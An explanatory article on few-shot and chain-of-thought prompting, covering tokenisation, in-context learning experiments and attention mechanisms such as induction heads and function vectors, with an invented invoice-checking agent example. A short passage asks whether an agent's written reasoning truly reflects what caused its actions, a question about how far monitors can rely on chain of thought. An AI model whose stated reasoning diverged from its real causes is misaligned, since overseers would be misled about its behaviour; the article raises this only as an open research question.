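# Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting in language-model agents: how they work, how far they can be relied on, and what they let a monitor see

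## Language models, prompts and agents

Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting are ways to get a language model to do a task by changing the text it receives, without retraining it. A few-shot prompt contains several worked examples of the task, each an input with its correct output, followed by a new input for the model to answer. A chain-of-thought prompt leads the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made few-shot prompting widely known with OpenAI's GPT-3. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added intermediate steps to the examples. Developers now use both techniques in agents, which are systems where a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a record or approving a payment, and uses the results to choose what to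 do next.

### Tokens, weights and the forward pass

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It processes text as tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer.", which one common method splits into seven tokens: "Lei", "den", "is", "beautiful", "in", "summer" and the full stop. A vocabulary of whole words would be impractically large and would still lack any word missing from the training text. Using single characters would avoid that problem but make every text many times longer. Byte pair encoding, a widely used compromise, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

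The network's computation depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights in 96 layers. A forward pass runs the input through all the layers once and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, after "The cat sat on the", "mat" might get 0.3 and "sofa" 0.1. Every forward pass in GPT-3 uses the same 96 layers, whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a sum.

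A forward pass yields one token, so longer text takes a loop. A program runs a pass, picks a token from the resulting probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the next pass on the lengthened text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The program may always pick the most probable token, which is greedy decoding, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. For a text of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ the whole process amounts to

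$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_k) = P(x_1)\prod_{i=2}^{k} P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

Everything to the right of the bar is input to the pass that produces $x_i$, including the tokens the model has just written. If the model writes "24 pens" as an intermediate result, the next pass can use that 24. If it wrongly writes 26, the next pass receives the 26 instead. The model does not have to continue from its own mistakes during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that the input at each position is then the true preceding text, even where the model guessed wrong.

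The context window must hold both the prompt and the output. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the window as all the text a model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself. It likens the window to a working memory, separate from the far larger body of training text. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 for a model released in September 2026. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so at that rate the window has grown from about five pages to 2,500.

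### Training changes weights, prompting does not

In pretraining, a program runs the model over a corpus of text, often trillions of tokens long, and compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next. It then adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. Brown and colleagues, who wanted to avoid the need for such datasets, wrote in 2020 that fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task.

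Prompting involves only forward passes. The user puts an instruction, some examples or both into the context window, and the weights don't change. In-context learning is any change in the model's behavior caused by this text, and it lasts only as long as the text stays in the window. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model as a function from a prompt to an answer, with no memory between calls. A chatbot can refer back to the start of a conversation because the software around the model resends the earlier messages with each new one.

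"Learning" is a loose word for what a model does with the examples in a few-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues used it but left open whether the model picks up a new task from the examples or recognises one from pretraining.

How much a prompt must contain depends on how the model was trained. A base model, such as the original 2020 GPT-3, has only been pretrained, and it continues the text it receives. Given only a question, it may continue with more questions, as if the text were a quiz sheet. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained on instructions paired with suitable responses, and usually on people's preferences between responses, so a plain request tends to be enough. A reasoning model has been trained with reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers a program can check, and it writes a long chain of thought without being asked. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were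 early examples.

### One task in four prompts

Suppose a clerk wants to know how many pens are usable from a delivery of four boxes of six, with five pens broken. The answer is 19. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples:

```
Work out how many items are usable.

Delivery: 4 boxes of 6 pens, 5 pens broken
Usable:
```

The prompt ends after the last label, and the model's answer is whatever it writes next. This prompt doesn't specify the form of the answer, which could be a bare number or a full sentence. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases for this reason. They gave the example of a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, which leaves even a person unsure what to include.

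A one-shot prompt adds a single worked example:

```
Work out how many items are usable.

Delivery: 3 bags of 8 apples, 4 apples rotten
Usable: 20

Delivery: 4 boxes of 6 pens, 5 pens broken
Usable:
```

People often receive tasks in this way, as a description with one demonstration, and that was the reason for treating it as a separate case. A few-shot prompt has several examples:

```
Work out how many items are usable.

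Delivery: 3 bags of 8 apples, 4 apples rotten
Usable: 20

Delivery: 2 crates of 10 jars, 3 jars cracked
Usable: 17

Delivery: 5 packs of 4 bulbs, 6 bulbs dead
Usable: 14

Delivery: 4 boxes of 6 pens, 5 pens broken
Usable:
```

Few-shot prompts for GPT-3 usually contained between 10 and 100 examples, because that was how many would fit into its context window of 2,048 tokens. On most tasks, the model did better with more examples.

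All the examples so far go straight from the input to the answer. Wei and colleagues put a third element between them, the chain of thought, which they define as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. The same task then looks like this:

```
Work out how many items are usable.

Delivery: 3 bags of 8 apples, 4 apples rotten
Usable: 3 bags of 8 make 24 apples. 4 are rotten.
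24 - 4 = 20. The answer is 20.

Delivery: 2 crates of 10 jars, 3 jars cracked
Usable: 2 crates of 10 make 20 jars. 3 are cracked.
20 - 3 = 17. The answer is 17.

Delivery: 4 boxes of 6 pens, 5 pens broken
Usable:
```

A model that follows the pattern will write that four boxes of six make 24 pens, subtract five, and only then give 19. The 24 is already in its context when it generates the final number. An explanation written after the answer could not affect it, since no token can influence the ones before it. Wei and colleagues used one set of eight such examples, written by hand, for most of their arithmetic tests. The largest models more than doubled their score on a set of school mathematics problems.

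Worked examples are not the only way to bring out the steps. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got them with a single fixed sentence and no examples at all:

```
Delivery: 4 boxes of 6 pens, 5 pens broken
Usable: Let's think step by step.
```

A prompt can therefore have examples, written steps, both or neither. A reasoning model would normally produce a chain of thought even with the plain zero-shot prompt at the top of this list.

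### The agent loop

A language model alone only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The harness builds the prompt, finds any tool call in the model's output, runs it and puts the result into the next prompt. A tool is any function that the harness can run for the model, such as a web search or a database query.

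*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) adds written reasoning to this loop. At step $t$ the agent's context consists of all observations and actions so far, $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, and the agent picks the next action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which here is the language model. It chooses from a set of possible actions, $\mathcal{A}$. For the paper's question-answering agent, these were searching for a Wikipedia page, looking up a phrase on the page, and finishing with an answer. ReAct adds a second set, $\mathcal{L}$, which contains any text the model might write, so the agent now chooses from $\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$. A choice $\hat{a}_t$ from $\mathcal{L}$ is called a thought. It has no effect outside the model and returns no observation. It only extends the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, which later thoughts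 and actions can draw on.

The model in those experiments had fixed weights and had not been trained to use this format. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote complete records of thoughts, actions and observations by hand and put them in the prompt as examples. They used six for questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles and three for fact-checking. The ReAct agent thus used a few-shot prompt whose examples contained chains of thought. In question answering, the model wrote a thought before every action. In tasks with long sequences of actions, such as a text-based household game, it wrote thoughts only occasionally and determined where to place them.

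The following example is invented but typical of office work. An agent is instructed to check invoice 2041 against the purchase order and the delivery record, approve payment if all three agree, and otherwise hold the invoice and give the reason.

| Step | Thought | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the invoice before I can compare anything. | `read_invoice(2041)` | 40 boxes of paper at 12 euros, total 480 euros, order 877 |
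| 2 | 40 × 12 = 480, so the total is right. Next, the order. | `read_order(877)` | 40 boxes of paper at 12 euros |
| 3 | Quantity and price match. Now I should check what arrived. | `read_delivery(877)` | 36 boxes received, 4 to follow |
| 4 | The invoice is for 40 boxes but only 36 came. 4 × 12 = 48 euros too much. I should hold it. | `hold_invoice(2041, "Billed for 40 boxes, received 36")` | Invoice 2041 on hold |

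Such a record of thoughts, actions and observations is called a trajectory. The thought at step 4 can combine the price and quantity from step 1 with the delivery count from step 3 because the harness has kept them all in the context. If the agent had misread the delivery record as 40 boxes, that error would also have stayed in the context, and approval would probably have followed.

Tool calls also differ in how much harm a mistake could do. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, distinguishes read-only queries, which carry little risk, from actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments. In Xu's version of the loop, each action the model proposes is checked before it is executed, and if the action is risky, the agent may gather more evidence or ask a person to confirm it. In the invoice case, a cautious office would let the agent read records freely but have a person confirm any payment.

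In longer tasks, the context fills up with tool results, the model's own reasoning and the user's messages, as He (2026) notes in *Context engineering*. For some models, Anthropic requires developers to send the model's thinking back to it along with the tool result (*Understanding the context window*). Developers can also shorten the context as it grows. Anthropic offers compaction for long conversations and ways to clear old tool results and thinking. A saved trajectory may therefore contain steps that are no longer in the model's context when it chooses its next action.

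Anyone who uses such an agent needs to know for which tasks and models examples and written steps improve the result, and how often a chain of thought that looks sound leads to a wrong answer or a wrong payment. Anyone monitoring the agent also needs to know what the thought column reveals about its behavior. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added in the same sentence that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question. At step 4, the agent wrote that it was holding the invoice because four boxes were missing. It is unclear whether that reason produced the tool call, or whether the thought column would have shown a different cause.

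## What examples in a prompt contribute

Examples in a prompt can improve a model's answers by showing which of its existing skills to apply or by supplying a rule it lacks. Suppose a support desk wants a model to sort complaints into "refund" and "repair". The model already knows what those words mean, so a few examples mainly show it that the answer should be one of the two. If the desk files complaints under "Q7" and "Q9" instead, the model has to work out from the examples what each code means.

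### In-context learning, fine-tuning and instructions

In-context learning, a change that comes from the prompt and not from the weights, comes down to a comparison of probabilities. A model with weights $\theta$ that receives $K$ examples and a new input $x$ draws its answer $y$ from the probabilities

$$p_\theta(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_K, y_K, x).$$

The examples have had an effect if the model's output probabilities with them differ from $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probabilities it computes without them. A difference counts as an effect even if the answers don't get better.

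Fine-tuning changes $\theta$ itself, after which the model no longer needs the examples in its prompt. It also uses each example as a separate case, while a prompt joins them into one continuous text. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, found that this joining can make the output worse. When they put one translated sentence before the sentence GPT-3 had to translate, the model sometimes continued as if both belonged to the same story, and its translations got worse.

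An instruction such as "Translate French to English" names the task without demonstrating it. Like examples, it acts through the context window, and Brown and colleagues counted its effect as in-context learning too. Instruction tuning is different because it changes the model's weights.

### What GPT-3 gained from examples

Brown and colleagues measured the effect of examples in eight models, from one with 125 million weights up to GPT-3. The gain varied widely between tasks, as these percentages of correct answers from GPT-3 show:

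| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Removing stray characters from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Both sets of factual questions draw on knowledge in the weights, but the gain on WebQuestions was about four times as large. Brown and colleagues suspected that its questions, or the expected style of answer, were unlike most of the training text. In LAMBADA, the model has to supply the final word of a passage. Without examples, nothing in the prompt shows that the answer must be exactly one word, so the model also gives probability to longer continuations. Fill-in-the-blank examples solved that problem, although giving only one made results worse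 than giving none.

The stray-character task is different because GPT-3 could hardly do it without examples. Given "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", it had to return "succession". Such puzzles are unlikely to occur in ordinary text, so Brown and colleagues took the result as a sign that the model learned the task from its prompt, though they could not confirm it. The reversed-words task was equally artificial, but a hundred examples did not help the model with it.

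Larger models usually gained more from examples. On LAMBADA, examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10% but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20%. With examples of two-digit addition, GPT-3 got every sum right, but the next largest model, with 13 billion weights, solved only about half.

### The argument that examples locate a task

Reynolds and McDonell objected to the idea that GPT-3 was learning in most of these cases. A few French sentences with their English versions, for example, contain hardly any of the vocabulary and grammar of either language, so a model that translates well after seeing them must already have had the knowledge in its weights. The examples only indicate that the user wants a translation. If so, another clear signal should work as well, even one without examples.

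One test of French-to-English translation compared prompts with and without examples, using BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. On the larger of two GPT-3 models, a prompt with just the label "French:", the sentence, and the label "English:" scored 33.3, while a ten-example prompt in OpenAI's style scored 27.9. On the smaller model, the ten-example prompt did slightly better than the labels alone, at 25.1 against 23.5, but a prompt that announced a "masterful French translator" scored 26.5 with no examples.

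The result supports the argument in the case of translation, with some reservations. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples, higher than any score in the new experiment, and Reynolds and McDonell couldn't run a prompt that long. They also couldn't reproduce OpenAI's other scores. The same one-shot prompt gave them 24.1, while OpenAI had reported 31.4. Translation is also the task for which their first premise is most plausible. The premise is much weaker for removing stray characters, where a few examples contain the whole rule. Brown and colleagues had said that GPT-3 must have learned translation in pretraining and had probably learned word puzzles from the prompt.

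Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) gave the location view a mathematical basis in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They proved that if the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can efficiently pick out one of them from examples, and that this involves identifying the task more than learning it. The proof assumes that the task is in the mixture, so it doesn't show what happens with a new one.

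### Task recognition and task learning

The dispute is easier to test with two terms from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. Task recognition means using examples to identify a task the model already knows. Task learning means using them to pick up an input-output rule the model did not already have. If a model relies on recognition alone, it makes no difference which label belongs to which input:

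$$p_\theta(y \mid x, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

The left side contains the examples as pairs. The right side contains the same inputs and the same labels as two separate collections. Researchers can therefore tell the two abilities apart by tampering with the labels. The following invented product reviews show the main variants:

| Review in the prompt | Correct | Random | Flipped | Abstract |
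|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived early, works perfectly. | positive | negative | negative | 0 |
| Broke on the first day. | negative | negative | positive | 1 |
| Best kettle I have owned. | positive | positive | negative | 0 |
| Too noisy to use. | negative | positive | positive | 1 |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much correct labels matter in a prompt's examples by replacing them with random ones. They ran six language models, ranging in size from 774 million weights to GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though cost limited the two largest models to six of the datasets. Each prompt had 16 examples, and they used two methods of getting an answer from each model. Correctly labeled examples generally raised scores well above the zero-shot level. Random labels lowered those scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average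 of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to generate the label directly. When Min and colleagues broke up the format by listing only inputs or only labels, scores were close to those without examples, or worse. The models evidently used the examples to identify the type of input text, the possible answers and the format. They had learned the link between a glowing review and the word "positive" mostly in pretraining.

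The averages hide some exceptions. On one set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered the score of the model GPT-J by nearly 14 points. Experiments with random labels are also limited in what they can show. The labels contain no rule, so they can't reveal whether a model could learn a new one, and in a two-way task about half of them are still correct.

Flipped labels do contain a rule, one that contradicts the words' normal meaning. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the example labels in six two-way classification tasks, with 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would get 0%, and one that guessed would get about 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it gave the flipped answer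 more than three quarters of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers. The original GPT-3 models dropped to the level of guessing but no lower.

Instruction tuning also made a difference. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. Yet Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning strengthens a model's ability to learn a mapping from inputs to labels, but strengthens its reliance on the usual meanings of words even more.

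Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and abstract labels on 16 datasets, using three families of models. They used random labels to measure task recognition and abstract labels to measure task learning. With random labels, accuracy was above chance even for models with 350 million weights and eight examples, but it stayed about the same with larger models or more examples. With abstract labels, small models did poorly, but large ones improved as examples were added. Given 16 examples, the biggest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary numbers as with correct, meaningful labels. This effect of model size explains much of the disagreement with Min and colleagues, who had mostly tested models of 13 billion weights or fewer. Pan and colleagues cautioned that a model might also handle abstract labels by connecting them to concepts it already has, which would be an advanced kind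 of recognition.

### What newer models learn from examples

Tests from 2025 confirm that task learning occurs, but they do not clearly show the model size at which it starts. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models with flipped examples gave the flipped label 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. Guessing between two labels would produce about the same result, so the examples had weakened the old rule without establishing the new one. However, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that on tasks that depend mainly on the supplied text, every model learned the flipped labels, including two with only about 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights.

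The effect of examples probably also depends on how strong a tendency they have to overcome. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed far more examples to adopt flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona.

A cleaner test uses rules that the model is unlikely to have met. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and gave models between 0 and 512 solved problems to infer the change from. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then levelled off. Two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights learned nothing. The 72-billion-weight version got 44.1% right after 512 examples, not counting problems where ordinary arithmetic gives the same answer. It got 81.7% when the prompt stated the rule in one sentence and gave no examples.

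Reynolds and McDonell were therefore right about tasks like translation, but their account does not extend to every task. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, also take a middle position, concluding that in-context learning goes beyond memorised training text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm that would apply a rule regardless of what the symbols mean. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found different components inside the model for recognising a task and for learning one.

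### When more examples help

Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random. One would expect this from task recognition, since a few examples are enough to show the possible labels and the format. Longer context windows have since allowed prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, a technique known as many-shot prompting.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that accuracy kept rising with thousands of examples on many datasets with a large number of labels. Sorting a bank's customer messages into dozens of categories is one such task. The model can't learn from the category names alone exactly where the bank draws the line between a "late" and a "missing" transfer, so further examples add information. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024)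 found gains on image tasks too. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of examples on nine of ten datasets, while GPT-4o improved less steadily.

When a model already knows a task, extra examples add little and can make its answers worse. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) compared prompts with 8 examples to prompts with 250 or 400 on three tests of mathematics and science. With the longer prompts, one score fell from 86.3 to 82.3, and the other two changed by less than a point (94.5 to 95.1 and 57.1 to 56.7). The longer prompts also led to more answers in the wrong format. In *AdapShot* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), the performance of several models rose, peaked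 and then dropped sharply beyond 900 examples. The best number of examples varies, so a developer has to find it by testing the model on the task.

Bertsch and colleagues found that fine-tuning needs more examples than in-context learning but can outperform it when more are available. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, three examples in a prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000.

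### Order, wording and choice of examples

In 2022, Min and colleagues cited several reports that in-context learning was brittle, meaning that two prompts with the same information could give quite different results. Recent tests have found the same problem in newer models, although mostly in small ones.

The order of the examples can change a model's output. *OptiSeq* (2025) describes a task in which Llama-3-8B had to write a sequence of calls to software tools after seeing three examples. Three of the six possible orders led to correct calls and the other three to wrong ones, and the model's own probabilities barely distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones. *Order Matters* (2025) tested classification and text generation in open models with up to 27 billion parameters and in GPT-5 nano, and found that rearranging the same examples changed the results about as much as replacing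 them with different ones. Testing 64 to 128 orders was enough to find one close to the best, but this requires a small set of solved problems and many extra runs. Bertsch and colleagues found that order matters less in very long prompts, as long as examples with the same label are not grouped together.

Wording can matter even when the prompt contains no examples. In Reynolds and McDonell's translation experiment, OpenAI's zero-shot prompt scored 18.7 on the larger model, while the prompt with only two labels and colons scored 33.3. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) asked five open models with 3 to 9 billion weights whether one sentence follows from another. Short, direct prompts matched or beat more complicated methods, and a few examples representing each label matched or beat larger sets.

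The same experiments included one-shot prompts, which are the extreme case of unbalanced labels because their single example shows the model only one of the possible answers. For most of the models, accuracy depended on which label the example had, and it was highest when the example's second sentence followed from the first.

The choice of examples has the best-documented effect. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (Kweon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with no examples, random examples and examples selected to cover the topics of each question. On a task of deciding whether a sentence contained the answer to a question, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 53.7% with no examples, 72.8% with random ones and 81.4% with selected ones. On a set of common-sense questions, random examples slightly lowered the same model's score, from 64.7%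 to 63.5%, while selected examples raised it to 68.6%.

A single poorly chosen example can lower a model's accuracy. In *You Only Edit Once*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with four examples that a program had picked for similarity to the question. They tried every way of deleting one example or swapping it for another. With the best change for each question, accuracy at sorting questions by type rose by 16.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 26.0 for Llama-3-8B. Those figures are upper limits, because the researchers used the true answers to pick the change, and with many changes to try, some will produce the right answer by luck. Random changes gave almost no gain on average. A small model trained to choose the change without seeing the answers raised accuracy by 7.4 and 8.2 points, respectively. In one-shot prompts, it raised average accuracy across three datasets and four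 models from 81.2% to 88.1%.

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 30 billion weights and from tasks with short, fixed answers. *Order Matters* did not test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model, and it lists as an open question whether the findings hold for them. It is therefore uncertain how much example order still affects the strongest models of 2026. For the small open models that many developers run themselves, a score from a single few-shot prompt depends on the choice and order of examples as well as the model's ability.

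## How a transformer uses examples in its context

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which information passes between tokens through an operation called attention. An example in the prompt can affect the answer only through attention, so most research on how examples work starts there. Some studies identify the parts of the network that use the examples, while others describe the outcome mathematically, as a form of statistical inference or as a small training run inside the forward pass.

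### Attention

At each layer, a transformer has a vector (a list of numbers) called a hidden state for every token in the context. Each layer adds to this hidden state, partly through attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and partly through a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

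An attention head computes a score $s_i$ for each position $i$ up to the current one, converts the scores into weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to one, and uses them to average the positions' value vectors $v_i$:

$$u = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

With only two positions, the one whose score is higher by 3 gets about 95% of the weight. Training determines which positions match and therefore score highly, and what their value vectors contain. A head "attends to" the positions it gives a lot of weight. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model used in several of the experiments below, has 28 layers of 16 heads each. To find out what a head does, researchers remove its output, or replace it with the head's output on another prompt, and see how the model's answers change.

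### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. If a text contains token A followed by B, and A comes up again, the head makes B more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how two heads in different layers do this together. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached another "Mrs", and treat each word as one token:

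1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" adds information about the preceding token to each hidden state. The state at "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" gives high scores to positions that record "Mrs" as their preceding token. Most of its weight therefore goes to "Dursley".
3. The head copies information about "Dursley" to the current position, which raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

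*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the mechanism needs two layers because "Dursley" and the second "Mrs" share no information until the first step is complete. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, but it can also mislead the model. Once induction heads had formed, models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage that had mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice.

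Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, at which point the model gives the correct 500th token roughly 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which normally cannot form induction heads, did not show this rise until the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough. In small models made up only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

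The last input in a few-shot prompt is usually new, so literal copying isn't enough. Some induction heads in a 13-billion-weight model also responded to similar tokens. One was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. It was in effect finding similar examples and reusing their labels.

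### Task vectors and function vectors

A model might also condense the examples into a representation of the task and then apply that to the new input. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this idea by moving a hidden state from one prompt to another. One of their prompts was "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which the model should answer "Yellow". The experiment went as follows:

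1. Run the model on the examples, but with a dummy input, "Plum →", at the end.
2. Save the hidden state of the last arrow at an intermediate layer. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone and replace the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers produce the answer.

The final run contains no examples, and the saved state comes from a prompt that doesn't mention corn. If the answer is still "Yellow", the vector must carry information about the task in general. Hendel and colleagues tested the procedure on 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, using models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. It kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of an ordinary few-shot prompt. Without examples or a vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

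They also gave a model examples of one task and the vector from another. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list but the vector came from the task of picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. It relied mainly on the vector even though it could still attend to the examples.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry such information. They shuffled the answers in a few-shot prompt, so that the examples no longer showed a rule. Then they replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector $v_t$ for a task $t$ is the sum of these average outputs, $\bar{a}^t_h$, over the set $\mathcal{H}$ of heads with the largest effects:

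$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \bar{a}^t_h.$$

For GPT-J, they used ten heads. They added the vector to the hidden state of the last token in a prompt without examples, about a third of the way through the layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. They counted only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restored. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words 'The word "x", means', with a real word in place of x, GPT-J produced the antonym 55.2% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) found similar vectors for relations such as "above" in models that process images.

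Todd and colleagues emphasised that a function vector triggers a procedure in the later layers instead of performing the task itself. One would expect this from task recognition.

A single vector has limits. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples and acts like one representative example. If so, it would not be enough for tasks that one example cannot convey. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, found that fixed vectors fail on complex tasks, where the answer depends on the details of the input. They also derived an exact expression for what examples do to the output $u$ of any attention head:

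$$u = w\,u' + b.$$

Here $u'$ is the head's output when the examples are masked, $w$ is the share of its attention on the rest of the prompt, and $b$ is what the head takes from the examples. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the examples, then $w = 0.7$. The examples add $b$ to the output and also scale down $u'$. Because $u'$ depends on the new input, the effect of this scaling does too, and adding a fixed vector doesn't account for that. Xiong and colleagues saved average values of $w$ and $b$ for each task and applied them to prompts without examples. Across four models and eight tasks, including mathematics problems, this gave better results overall than fixed vectors and came much closer to the accuracy of a real few-shot prompt.

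### Which heads do the work

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. Removing the function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy much more than removing the induction heads. Some heads belong partly to both types, so the researchers also removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

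This result seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues mostly because the two studies use "in-context learning" to mean different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how well a model predicts tokens late in a text, not its accuracy on few-shot tasks. By their measure, induction heads were more important than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in three models with different layer designs. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had started as induction heads earlier in training, while none had changed in the opposite direction.

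Yang and colleagues grouped attention heads by what they contribute to the answer. Recognition heads push the hidden state towards the set of labels in the examples, such as "positive" and "negative". Learning heads push it towards the correct label and away from the others. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the same number of learning heads reduced that share by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%, as the models more often chose the wrong label.

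Recognition heads also attend more to the labels in the examples, while learning heads attend more to the new input. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no rule to learn, removing the learning heads made hardly any difference. "Recognition" and "learning" have narrower meanings here than in task recognition and task learning as defined earlier. A learning head that pushes the model towards answering "positive" for a glowing review may be using a connection from pretraining, so finding such a head doesn't prove that the model has acquired a new rule.

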